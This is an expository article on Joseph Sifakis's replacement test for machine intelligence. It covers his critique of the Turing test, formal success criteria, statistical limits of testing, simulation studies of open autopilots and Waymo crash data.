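# Joseph Sifakis's replacement test for machine intelligence

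## Who Joseph Sifakis is and why he rejects the Turing test

The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis proposed the replacement test in the early 2020s as a way to judge machine intelligence. A system passes if it can take over a task from another system and succeed wherever the other does, in a stated setting and by a stated criterion. For example, a machine might replace a human at driving a car or answering questions. Sifakis (2023) presented the test in *Testing System Intelligence* as a generalisation of the Turing test, which he thinks misses many aspects of human intelligence.

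Sifakis works at Verimag, a laboratory of the Université Grenoble Alpes in France. In 2007 he shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his part in developing model checking. In model checking, an engineer writes a mathematical model of a system and a property the system must have, and a program searches the states the model can reach until it confirms the property or finds a run that violates it. His later work concerns autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, which pursue goals among people and physical objects with little or no human intervention. Anyone who certifies a flight controller has to state what property it should have and what observation would show that the property is missing. Sifakis asks the same of anyone who claims that a system is intelligent. He writes that it is "technically irrelevant chatter" to credit a system with a property without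 giving criteria for checking it.

### Turing's game and four objections

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An examiner exchanges typed messages with two hidden players. In the first version, a man pretends to be a woman, while a woman tries to help the examiner tell them apart. Turing then asks whether the examiner will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. Most later versions set a machine against a human, with each claiming to be the human. Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average examiner would have no more than a 70% chance of guessing right after five minutes. Contest organisers have often treated that figure as the pass mark, which Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues describe as a misreading in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025).

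Sifakis's first objection to the Turing test is that a typed conversation doesn't test how humans move about or behave socially. Turing left the body out on purpose because he saw little point in dressing up a thinking machine in "artificial flesh". The two men therefore disagree about what intelligence covers. Sifakis's view comes from the systems he studies, where a program may discuss overtaking a lorry very well but be unable to do it.

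Sifakis also objects that the examiner decides by subjective criteria. The philosopher Ned Block made the same objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981, noting that examiners may mark down an intelligent machine for its machine-like style or be fooled by a mindless one. His example of the second error was ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's sentences back into questions. Its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

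The test also doesn't specify the mix of questions, though some favour the human capacity for abstract reasoning and others call for heavy computation. Finally, Sifakis repeats the cognitive scientist Robert French's observation that failing the test proves nothing, since an intelligent machine might fail because it doesn't sound human. This is hardly an objection to Turing, who offered the test as a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a necessary one. But it leaves a pass as the only useful result, and Sifakis wants practical criteria for deciding when a pass is good evidence.

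Sifakis's replacement test keeps the form of Turing's proposal. Both are operational definitions, meaning they define intelligence by a procedure that someone can carry out. Sifakis considers this one of the Turing test's main strengths over other definitions.

### The lookup argument

Sifakis also argues that a machine could pass the test by looking up answers in a table, even with a fair examiner and well-chosen questions. A written language has a finite number of characters, so if questions and answers have a maximum length, there are only finitely many pairs that match a question with an acceptable answer. A finite memory could in principle store all of these pairs, and a machine with that memory could answer every question acceptably. Sifakis concludes that if conversation really captured human intelligence, such a machine would be at least as intelligent as a human, and quicker, which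 he thinks defeats the purpose of the test.

Block had worked out the same idea in detail. He imagined a team of programmers listing every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and keeping those in which one party's remarks all make sense. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin the same way as the current one, picks one at random and types its next line. It converses sensibly for an hour, yet it has, in Block's phrase, "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers supplied all the wit in its replies. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the objection in 1956. Block concluded, more broadly than Sifakis does, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. This counts against any test that looks only at behaviour, including the replacement test. Sifakis grants that operational definitions ignore how a system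 is built.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts the logic but denies that it matters in practice. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, Shieber (2006) first explains how a few conversations can be evidence of a general ability. Suppose an examiner draws conversations at random from all possible ones, and the machine copes with more than three quarters of the sample. The chance that it could cope with fewer than half of all possible conversations shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, and with 300 conversations it is about one in ten billion. A machine that passes must therefore have sensible replies ready for a large share of all possible conversations, and if it works from a table, it needs room to store them.

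Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how much room the table would need. English carries about 5 bits of information per word, and people speak some 200 words a minute, which gives roughly 17 bits a second. Each additional bit doubles the number of conversations the table must cover, so the longest test it can pass, in seconds, is the base-2 logarithm of its capacity in bits, divided by 17. Shieber imagined a table that filled the universe and stored one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across and far smaller than any real storage could use. That table could cover only 37 seconds of conversation, and a universe ten times older would add little more than half a second. So large a table also could not deliver its answers in time, because signals cannot travel faster than light. When Shieber limited the table to a size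 that could answer in time, the maximum fell to 27 seconds.

Block anticipated this kind of reply. He estimated that an hour's test would require around 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, but said this didn't matter because he was attacking a definition, and a definition fails if a counterexample is even conceivable. He seems to be right about that. But Sifakis wants tests for systems that someone might build, and for that purpose Shieber's result removes most of the argument's force. A system that can hold up a conversation for ten minutes is not reading from a table of every possible exchange, though it may still not be intelligent. Block also described a hybrid that combines a modest store of conversations with ELIZA's tricks, and Shieber's arithmetic does not rule that out.

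### Do physical tasks escape?

Sifakis holds that the lookup argument does not apply to tasks whose inputs and outputs are physical quantities. A car's speed or its distance from a pedestrian can take infinitely many values, so no table could list every possible version of even a short drive.

But no machine receives infinitely many values. A sensor reports a distance to a limited number of digits, a limited number of times a second. A controller that reads ten sensors a hundred times a second, at 16 bits a reading, takes in at most 960,000 bits a minute. It can therefore receive at most 2 to the power 960,000 different minutes of input, which is an enormous but finite number. By Shieber's figures, a minute of conversation comes to about 1,000 bits. A lookup table for driving is much further out of reach than one for conversation, but the difference is one of degree.

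Block made this move in 1981. He argued that one could round off everything that reaches a person's senses, finely enough, without changing what the person does, and that we would not call Martians stupid for having eyes that work like digital cameras. Sifakis could reply that a road has infinitely many possible situations while a sensor has finitely many readings, so two situations may give identical readings even though one of them ends in a collision. That is true, but it applies equally to any digital controller, however clever, since it too must respond identically to identical readings.

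So if the lookup argument invalidates the Turing test, it also invalidates a driving test. In the same passage, Sifakis gives a better reason for treating the two differently. One can often state exactly what counts as success in a physical task, such as two cars not colliding, but nobody has managed to do this for good conversation.

### A thought experiment that became a contest

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argues that Turing did not mean people to carry out the test, at least not in the form it later took, though several of these complaints assume he did. On this reading, the 1950 paper contains a thought experiment, which Turing varied freely to answer successive critics. The emphasis on conversation also came from his opponents. Turing had been content with chess until 1949, when Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi dismissed it as rule-bound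 and insisted on mastery of language. The practical contests trace back to Joseph Weizenbaum, the inventor of ELIZA, who in 1966 called his own experiment a "striking form of Turing's test". The annual Loebner Prize rewarded chatbots built in that spirit from 1991 to 2019.

Gonçalves adds that Turing ruled out machines built specifically to pass. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that arranging a machine's education to produce a structure fixed in advance would be cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside it. The same rule would presumably disqualify the lookup table. But an examiner who sees only typed answers cannot tell how the machine produced them, so applying the rule requires examining the machine's inner workings, as Block said one must.

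The defence is persuasive as history, and it answers the complaints about biased examiners and loaded questions, since a thought experiment has neither. It is less useful to anyone who wants to test a machine. Turing did write of waiting for the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described", which Gonçalves takes to mean building a machine that learns to converse. Sifakis, however, values the test because people can run it, and some have now done so.

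### Language models in the game

Jones and Bergen (2026) report the fullest trial so far in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants and ran 1,023 games. In each, an examiner chatted on a split screen with a human and a machine for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. When the models were instructed to play a shy young person who knows internet slang, examiners picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Without that persona, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. Examiners picked ELIZA, included to check that they were paying attention, 23% of the time. In a further study of 396 games, each lasting 15 minutes, the newer GPT-5 reached 59% and LLaMa 56%.

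Temtsin and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They set no time limit, brought the players into a laboratory, and also ran Turing's game of the man and the woman for comparison. Examiners spotted the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games, but correctly identified the man and the woman in only 16 of 37. The researchers suspect that short time limits explain earlier passes, but their own data give this little support. Game length had no significant effect on whether the examiner was right, and their games against the machine averaged about 14 minutes, no longer than Jones and Bergen's extended ones. The older model and a prompt that asked for formal language seem at least as likely to explain the gap.

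These experiments give Sifakis's objection some support. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without adding to what the model knew. Scores also depended on the examiners. LLaMa, with its persona, won 65% of its games against the online participants and 45% against the undergraduates. Small talk came up in 61% of games and questions of knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and not knowing something was one of the better signs that a player was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence.

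The evidence is mixed for Turing's defenders. Fifteen minutes is far beyond Shieber's limit, so these models are not reciting from a complete table. But his proof requires examiners to draw at random from all possible conversations, and examiners who mostly make small talk don't do that. Gonçalves accepts that machines now pass, and considers it a real discovery that a system can master language by learning from patterns of use. Yet a persona written to win the game looks rather like the special coaching that Gonçalves says Turing excluded.

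The 73% score is also a problem because, if passing means that nobody can tell machine from human, the ideal score is 50%. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) makes this criticism of an earlier study by Jones and Bergen. An examiner who knew that the machine usually seemed more human could do well by always choosing the less convincing player as the human. Jones and Bergen reply that some people would also seem more human than others.

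### From going undetected to doing as well

Sifakis's own proposal at first kept Turing's standard of indistinguishability from a human. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) argued that a game of typed questions could not be the relevant test for machines meant to replace people at work. They proposed a "replacement game" in which a machine takes a human's place in a large organisation, with its whole environment around it, and passes if a human tester cannot detect the substitution. This extends Turing's game to physical and social work.

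The 2023 paper names this earlier one as the source of the replacement test, but the machine must now succeed in every case where the human does, and nobody has to mistake it for a human. If a self-driving car never tailgated and braked faster than any person could, a tester would pick it out within minutes. It would lose the replacement game but could still pass the replacement test. The examiner no longer has to guess which is the machine, but somebody has to define success beforehand.

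## How the replacement test is defined, with a worked example

Before running a replacement test, the tester has to choose S2, the system that does the task now, and S1, the candidate to replace it. Either may be a person, a program or a machine, but "a human driver" is too vague, because a learner and a professional will fail in different situations. United Nations Regulation 157, approved in 2021 for cars that keep their lane without a driver's help, avoids this problem by using a computer model of a "skilled and attentive human driver". *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) shows that the way testers set up the scenarios also matters, and that how much it matters depends on the driver model and the criterion they use.

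The test context C is the setting in which both systems work. For a self-driving car, Sifakis has in mind the operational design domain, a description of the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and traffic laws the car should be able to handle. A pass applies only to that context, so a car that can replace a driver on dry motorways may not be able to replace one on icy lanes.

The context determines the possible inputs, x, and the outputs the tester can observe, y. In a driving test, an input is a scenario, which includes the car's starting position, starting speed and destination. The output is the series of positions and speeds that follows, and doesn't include the driver's thoughts.

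Finally, the tester needs a success criterion P(x, y), which is true if y is a successful response to x and false if it is not. Sifakis writes the behaviour of a system as

y = C[S](x)

meaning that system S, placed in context C and given input x, produces output y. S1 can replace S2 if, for every possible input t,

P(t, C[S2](t)) ⇒ P(t, C[S1](t))

In words, S1 succeeds wherever S2 succeeds. Where S2 fails, S1 may do either. The two systems are equivalent if, for every t,

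P(t, C[S1](t)) = P(t, C[S2](t))

so that they succeed in the same cases and fail in the same cases. Their outputs may still differ, as when two drivers take slightly different lines round a bend. Equivalence amounts to each system being able to replace the other. A machine that does everything a human can do and more can therefore replace the human without being equivalent to one.

### Nine out of ten and still a fail

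Suppose a task consists of just ten driving scenarios, and the tester tries all of them on a human and a machine.

| Scenario | Human | Machine | Does the machine succeed if the human does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7: ordinary traffic | succeeds | succeeds | yes |
| 8: a police officer waves the car through a red light | succeeds | fails | no |
| 9 and 10: a child runs out from behind a parked van | fails | succeeds | the human fails, so nothing is required |

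The machine succeeds in nine scenarios and the human in eight, but the machine fails the test because only the human succeeds in scenario 8. The human can't replace the machine either, because only the machine succeeds in scenarios 9 and 10. So the definition does not rank every pair of systems.

A comparison of averages would favour the machine. Some tests of self-driving cars work this way. They aim to show a "positive risk balance", meaning that the car does better than human drivers overall. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) object in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* that this may overlook cases where the car fails and a human would have succeeded.

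Whether the stricter rule is right depends on the decision being made. If children run into the road more often than police officers direct traffic, a city might save lives by licensing the machine despite its failure in scenario 8. The replacement test instead checks whether the city would lose anything by replacing human drivers with the machine. For a task as broad as driving, the city would probably always lose something, since failing a single odd scenario is enough to fail the test.

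### What a badly chosen criterion does

If P requires only that the car avoid collisions, a parked car can replace any human driver. This problem arises in practice. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of eight openly available autopilots, several of which made no progress in some of the lane-change tests. Those runs would have passed a criterion limited to safety, as would a car that gives way at an empty junction.

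An easy scenario can also make a sound criterion useless. Li and colleagues describe a car joining a main road as another car approaches at the same speed. If the danger zone extends five metres either side of the merge point, the cars cannot collide as long as their distances from that point differ by more than ten metres. In that case, a car that ignores the other will pass. The researchers therefore want scenarios in which the car will fail unless it changes its speed.

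A criterion can also be so demanding that the human (S2) never meets it. The condition "if the human succeeds, the machine succeeds" is then vacuously true, so any machine can replace the human, even one that always fails. A tester who reports a pass should therefore also report how often the human succeeded.

The same feature of the rule is useful when a competent driver could not avoid a crash. In a review cited by Li and colleagues, other vehicles were to blame for 151 of 192 simulated accidents generated by AV-Fuzzer, a program that searches for dangerous traffic situations. Under the replacement rule, a crash does not count against the machine if a competent human would also have crashed. Similarly, Regulation 157 counts a collision as preventable only if the model driver would have avoided it.

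Sifakis says that a test should take response time into account, since a correct answer may come too late to be useful. He notes that this favours machines when the two systems otherwise perform equally well. In the ten-scenario example, suppose P now also requires the car to respond within one second, and the human takes two seconds to obey the police officer. The human now fails scenario 8. The machine still fails it too, but passes the test as long as it responds within one second in scenarios 1 to 7. The stricter criterion then turns a fail into a pass, even though the machine has not improved.

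P also doesn't distinguish failures by severity. If the human scrapes a bollard in some scenario and the machine hits a pedestrian, both count equally as failures. A tester who cares about severity has to write separate criteria for minor and serious failures.

### A yes or no for each task

The definition gives a yes-or-no result for a given task, context and criterion. Sifakis considers it meaningless to call one system smarter than another without naming the task and the criterion. Degrees of intelligence can be introduced by counting how many tasks a system can take over, or by using test scores. But in his framework, a car's driving score estimates how likely the car is to meet the criterion, not what share of a human driver's ability it has.

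Verdicts combine when they share the same context and criterion. For example, if a new autopilot can replace an old one, and the old one can replace a human, then the new one can replace the human.

A more serious limitation is that C[S](x) stands for a single output, as though a system always responded to the same input in the same way. People's responses vary, and so do those of language models, which usually pick their words partly at random. If a driver obeys the police officer nineteen times but misreads the signal the twentieth time, it is unclear whether the human "succeeds" in scenario 8.

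*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) deals with this by giving each scenario a probability of collision between 0 and 1. It then looks for the scenarios in which a skilled and attentive driver's chance of avoiding a collision is above a chosen threshold. One could similarly adapt Sifakis's rule so that S1 can replace S2 if, for every input, S1 is at least as likely to succeed as S2. When every probability is 0 or 1, this is the same as the original rule. The tester would have to repeat each scenario many times to estimate the probabilities.

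### The Turing test as a special case

Sifakis derives the Turing test from his definition of equivalence. The two systems are a human and a machine, the inputs are questions, and the outputs are answers. The context is the arrangement for exchanging messages, and P is whatever criteria the examiner applies to the answers.

This works only loosely, because answering well and sounding human are different criteria. Turing expected a machine playing his game to get some sums wrong on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. If P means "the answer is correct", those deliberate mistakes could make it fail the replacement test.

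If P means "the answer sounds human", the fit is closer, but still imperfect when the examiner talks to a human and a machine together. The examiner has to choose one of them as the human, so one succeeds and the other fails in every game, and two systems that get opposite verdicts are not equivalent by Sifakis's definition. The ideal score of 50% is an average over many games, but his definition doesn't use averages.

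### From one car to a road full of them

Sifakis extends the definition to groups by writing y = C[S1,...,Sn](x), where S1 to Sn are now n vehicles on the same roads. Each vehicle has its own starting position, speed and destination, and produces its own path. The tester can then ask whether n self-driving cars could replace n human drivers. P applies to all the paths together, so it can include conditions that no single car could meet or violate, such as the absence of congestion.

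Testing each car individually is not enough, because cars that pass can still block one another. Sifakis and Harel give the example of four cars that reach a four-way stop together, each obliged to give way to the car on its right. All four wait forever, though none has broken a rule or hit anything. Human drivers usually resolve this when one waves another through.

Avoiding collisions is easier to guarantee for a whole group than keeping traffic moving. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) shows that, under suitable traffic rules, the whole system is safe if each vehicle drives safely within the space the rules give it. But four cars could meet this safety condition by never moving. Jams can also develop when every car picks the route quickest for itself. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) mentions a fleet of robotaxis that blocked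 an intersection for hours, although each vehicle was following its own program correctly.

Sifakis distinguishes three levels of difficulty in building such groups. At the first level, the agents must not stop one another from reaching their individual goals. The cars at the four-way stop fail at this level. At the second, the agents must together deliver the service people want from the system. If every car eventually arrives but those on a side road wait forty minutes, the group has met only the first requirement. At the third and hardest level, the agents must cope together when conditions or goals change. If the traffic lights fail, they have to detect the danger, keep some traffic moving and then reorganise to restore normal service. Sifakis regards it as an open question how far designers can translate such group requirements into requirements for each agent.

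The formula also assumes a fixed number of vehicles, but on a real road cars come and go, and some may form and leave convoys. A tester could try many values of n, but would still have to describe these changes in the inputs.

### What the job demands beyond the test

The definition doesn't mention how a system works. To explain what it takes to do a human's job, Sifakis and Harel divide an autonomous agent into five functions. In a self-driving car, *perception* turns camera images and other signals into objects such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. *Reflection* uses these objects to build a model of the surroundings, including what each object might do next. *Goal management* selects the current goals, such as overtaking a lorry while avoiding collisions, and *planning* works out the braking, acceleration and steering needed to achieve them. The car repeats these four steps perhaps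 ten times a second.

*Knowledge management*, the fifth function, supplies and updates the knowledge the other four need, such as maps and the typical acceleration of a given kind of car. Sifakis and Harel mention an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. They argue that a person would not make this mistake, because people know that traffic lights do not hang in the sky.

In his 2026 paper, Sifakis rearranges these functions into three modules around a shared store of knowledge. One handles perception, and another reacts to events outside the agent. The third maintains the agent itself, for example by setting a goal to recharge when the battery runs low.

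The chosen context can leave out part of the task. A human driver uses eyes and hands, while a machine needs sensors to perceive the scene and actuators to brake and steer. If a simulator gives the autopilot the exact position of every pedestrian, passing the test is not evidence that the car could find them with its own cameras.

Engineers also have to analyse what could go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. Traditionally, they design a way to detect, contain and recover from each hazard. Sifakis and Harel cite a study that lists 176 types of hazard for self-driving vehicles, and they doubt that anyone can anticipate them all. They see more promise in adding a trusted monitor that checks the autopilot's output while the car is driving and switches to a simpler, trusted controller if something is wrong. This works only if the monitor detects the problem in time to act.

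A human supervisor kept in reserve needs enough time and information to understand the situation when the autopilot hands over control, and can make a manageable situation dangerous by intervening at the wrong moment. The system that replaces the driver is now the autopilot and its supervisor together. The tester has to test them as a pair, including handovers, because a pass by either one alone does not show that they would pass together.

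## How to gather evidence that a system passes

The definition of the replacement test covers every possible input, but a tester can usually try only some of them. A simple circuit with no memory is an exception, because it has few enough inputs for a tester to try them all. On a road, the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles alone allow more combinations than anyone could test.

Engineers can sometimes verify a system's behavior for every input, for example by model checking, which Sifakis helped to develop. Testing instead means running the system and observing what it does. Tests can reveal that a car sometimes collides at a junction, but they can't prove that it never will, however many it passes.

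Verification needs a model that people or programs can reason about. In 2023, Sifakis thought extracting one from a neural network was impractical. Anyone with a copy of a network can calculate its output for one input, layer by layer, but working out what it will do for all inputs is far harder because the network is complex and its units respond nonlinearly. Sifakis cites Reluplex, a 2017 program that proves properties of neural networks, as a sign that the task is possible in theory.

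That leaves black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs. With ordinary software, a tester can read the code and write a test for each branch, but a neural network has no such branches. Black-box testing cannot assess cognitive properties such as honesty, because inputs and outputs alone are not enough to establish them.

### Thirty-four thousand years without a failure

For safety-critical systems, Sifakis uses a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours. Suppose that a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system failing at rate λ would survive it only 5% of the time:

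e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For λ = 10⁻⁸, T is about 3 × 10⁸ hours, or 34,000 years for one unit running day and night. Ten thousand units could do it in three and a half years if none failed. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours. If the engineers changed the software during the test, they would, strictly speaking, have to start again.

Sifakis cites a 1993 analysis by Ricky Butler and George Finelli and concludes that random testing cannot establish reliability at this level. In his 2026 paper, he still calls such reliability "currently impossible to achieve with AI components". Under the same formula, more modest claims require far fewer tests. After 300 independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the system fails less than about 1% of the time.

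### Choosing the tests and scoring the results

Testers cannot try every input, so they need a reason to think the cases they tried are the ones that matter. In Sifakis's framework, a test case generator feeds inputs to the system, and an oracle decides whether each output meets the success criterion P. The oracle may be a program or a human expert, as long as it applies clear and justifiable criteria.

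Two functions describe the evidence. The efficiency function, eff(T), gives a number between 0 and 1 for how thoroughly a set of test cases T explores the behaviour relevant to P. For ordinary software, it might be the percentage of lines of code the tests run. The score function, sc(T,R), takes the test cases and the resulting outputs R and estimates how likely the system is to satisfy P. The score might be a success rate with a margin of error. Even a perfect score is weak evidence if the efficiency is low, as when someone tests a car only on empty roads.

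Sifakis requires three things of these functions:

- *Monotonicity*: adding test cases never lowers eff.
- *Consistency*: if P does not distinguish between two test cases, they have the same eff.
- *Reproducibility*: test sets with the same eff give similar scores, so that the result does not depend on which set the tester happened to pick.

Consistency allows a tester to sort cases into classes and try one from each. For example, Li and colleagues report that 52 of the 330 traffic scenarios generated by the tool DoppelTest ended in accidents, but only four of those were distinct cases. The other 48 differed only in objects that should not have affected the car's driving, so counting all 52 would greatly exaggerate the variety of the car's faults.

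Sifakis puts two test cases in the same equivalence class if P gives the same verdict on both. Taken literally, this makes all cases equivalent for a system that never fails, so one test would be enough. To be useful, the classes must be based on what the task requires and defined before anyone knows the verdicts.

Adversarial examples show what goes wrong when a system's results don't follow those classes. For example, someone alters a photograph of a cat too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier labels it a dog. The oracle treats the two photographs as the same test, so they should have the same efficiency and give similar scores. But the classifier passes one and fails the other, which violates reproducibility. A tester who chose only unaltered photographs would get a misleadingly good result. Sifakis suggests that testers could relax the requirement if they found statistical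 criteria for what causes such errors.

### From the solar system to ChatGPT

Sifakis compares six systems to show how the available evidence weakens as models and test methods run out.

| System | Property | How to choose tests | Oracle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | obeys Newton's theory | from a mathematical model | measurements | conclusive |
| Flight controller | safety | from a mathematical model | automated analysis | conclusive |
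| Human population | response to a vaccine | statistical sampling | experts analysing clinical data | statistical |
| Image classifier | tells cats from dogs | no adequate method yet | human with clear criteria | perhaps statistical |
| Simulated self-driving cars | obey traffic rules | no adequate method yet | automated analysis | perhaps statistical |
| ChatGPT | answers suit the questions | no adequate method yet | human with subjective criteria | none that is objective |

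The solar system is an awkward example of conclusive evidence because Mercury's orbit departs slightly from Newton's predictions, which astronomers knew for decades before Einstein explained it. The vaccine trial is a better guide for AI. Nobody has a detailed model of how a whole population will respond to a vaccine, but researchers can test a sample that represents its different groups. Self-driving cars have a clear P, but there is no equally good way to sample traffic.

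### Four autopilots at a junction

In their 2024 study, Li and colleagues tried to get round the sampling problem by concentrating on the hardest situations a car should be able to handle. They simulated four openly available autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and the ones built into the Carla and LGSVL simulators. The scenarios covered merging, changing lanes, and crossing junctions with give-way signs or traffic lights.

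The method starts from what the car can physically do. Suppose a car running Apollo approaches a give-way sign at 10 metres per second and needs to travel 40 metres to clear the junction. By the researchers' figures, this takes 3.2 seconds at full acceleration, and the car leaves the junction at 15 metres per second. It then needs another 31.7 metres to stop. In the same 3.2 seconds, another car approaching on the main road at 80 km/h covers 71 metres. Crossing is therefore safe if the other car is at least 71 metres away and the road beyond the junction is clear for at least 31.7 metres, and the Apollo car should wait otherwise.

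The researchers placed their test cases around such limits. They made sure a safe response always existed, so any failure was the autopilot's fault. A program then checked each simulated run for collisions and broken rules, such as stopping inside the junction. Of the 14,506 test cases, 3,962 (27%) revealed a defect. The rate was highest at junctions with give-way signs (50%) and lowest for merging (17%). Autoware never changed lanes, so it had no recorded failures at lane changes.

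The researchers deliberately looked for failures, so the 27% is not an estimate of how often these autopilots fail in traffic. They also fixed the autopilots' random settings and the timing of their software to make the results repeatable, which meant each autopilot showed only one of the ways it might behave.

Testing at the limits saves a lot of work if an autopilot that passes there also passes when it has more room. In 2024, the researchers saw this assumption fail only for Apollo. They then tested four autopilots that use a neural network for the whole task, from camera image to steering. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports safety problems in all four. Across the group, these included accidents, traffic violations and unintended changes of route.

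When Li and colleagues analysed all eight autopilots together later in 2025, five of them, Apollo and the four neural ones, broke the assumption. They could pass a hard test and then crash, or wait needlessly, in an easier version of it. In one merging test, the autopilot LMDrive pulled out safely ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass, though the second car should have made no difference.

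A successful stop from a higher speed does not guarantee a successful stop from a lower one. Apollo needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and it covers the last 20.4 metres after slowing to 15 metres per second. But if the test begins at 15 metres per second, Apollo needs 31.7 metres, because its braking force depends partly on how long it has been braking. Seven of the eight autopilots had this fault in braking, and all eight had a similar fault in acceleration.

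These results undermine worst-case testing, since a tester can no longer assume that a system that passes hard cases will also pass easy ones. The researchers conclude that designers need to make autopilots testable from the start. Their suggestion that commercial systems probably share the defects is less well supported. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Autoware in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, which is roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver and far more often than the best commercial robotaxis.

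### What 271 million miles can establish

By the end of June 2026, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their record with the crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death and 82% fewer that set off an airbag, regardless of fault. The 95% reduction amounts to 55 crashes, which implies that the cars had about three, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

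An independent study found a smaller but still large advantage for Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered about 50 million miles. The advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

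If Waymo's cars average 20 miles an hour, they have driven for about 14 million hours, less than a twentieth of the failure-free time that the target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour requires. If only crashes with serious injuries or deaths count as failures, their failure rate is around 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about twenty times the target. The human benchmark is about four hundred times the target, so a machine could replace human drivers and still be far less reliable than Sifakis wants critical systems to be.

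Sifakis distrusts evidence of this kind. In 2023, he objected to a claim of safety based on 10 billion simulated miles, because nobody had shown how those miles related to the variety of real driving. Li and colleagues make a similar objection to the incident rates that companies publish, which they say "may be superficial". A car can drive a long way on a quiet motorway without having to resolve a conflict with another vehicle. They would rather count the conflicts and record how each one ended. They also cite an estimate that it would take more than 11 billion miles to prove a self-driving car safe.

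The complaint applies less to Waymo's comparison than to simulated mileage, because Waymo's cars encounter real traffic situations in their natural proportions and the human benchmark comes from the same areas. The figure of 11 billion miles is for deaths, which are rare enough to require an enormous sample. Injuries are more common, so they require a smaller one. Researchers have also begun to analyze different kinds of conflict separately. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts an analysis by Kusano and colleagues that divided crashes over 56.7 million Waymo miles into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the open autopilots did badly.

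The comparison is limited mostly by context. Waymo's human benchmark covers surface streets, not motorways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Minor crashes are also hard to compare because human drivers leave many unreported.

A large sample of ordinary days can also miss a rare event that affects every car at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo robotaxis stopped and blocked roads. A stationary car seldom injures anyone, so the episode barely changes the rate of injuries per mile. If the criterion included keeping traffic moving, the episode would count as a failure in a situation that most human drivers managed.

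Crash rates are therefore good evidence that replacing average human drivers with these cars on these streets would reduce injuries. But the replacement test requires the cars to succeed in every case where a human would. Crash rates cannot establish that, and the blackout is evidence against it.

### Language, with and without a proof checker

Sifakis considers rigorous testing of language models almost impossible, for two reasons. Nobody has specified precisely what makes a response to a prompt correct, so there is no agreed P. There is also no measure of coverage for natural language, so a tester cannot tell how much of it a thousand questions cover. He adds that success on benchmarks does not make up for these gaps, because nobody can show that the benchmarks are unbiased.

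The problem of coverage looks easier if the tester fixes the context, as the replacement test requires. For example, a company that wants a language model to take over its customer enquiries can test it on 300 enquiries drawn at random from last year's records. The sample needs to represent only the enquiries that this company receives, not all of English, though next year's may differ. Agreeing on the success criterion P is harder, because two supervisors may disagree about whether a reply was helpful, and a reply may please the customer and still be wrong.

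Sifakis makes an exception for language "restricted to subsets rooted in rigorous semantics". Formal mathematics is the clearest case. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, x is a mathematical statement and y is a proposed proof. P(x, y) is true if every step of y follows by the rules and the last step establishes x. The oracle is a program that returns the same result whoever runs it.

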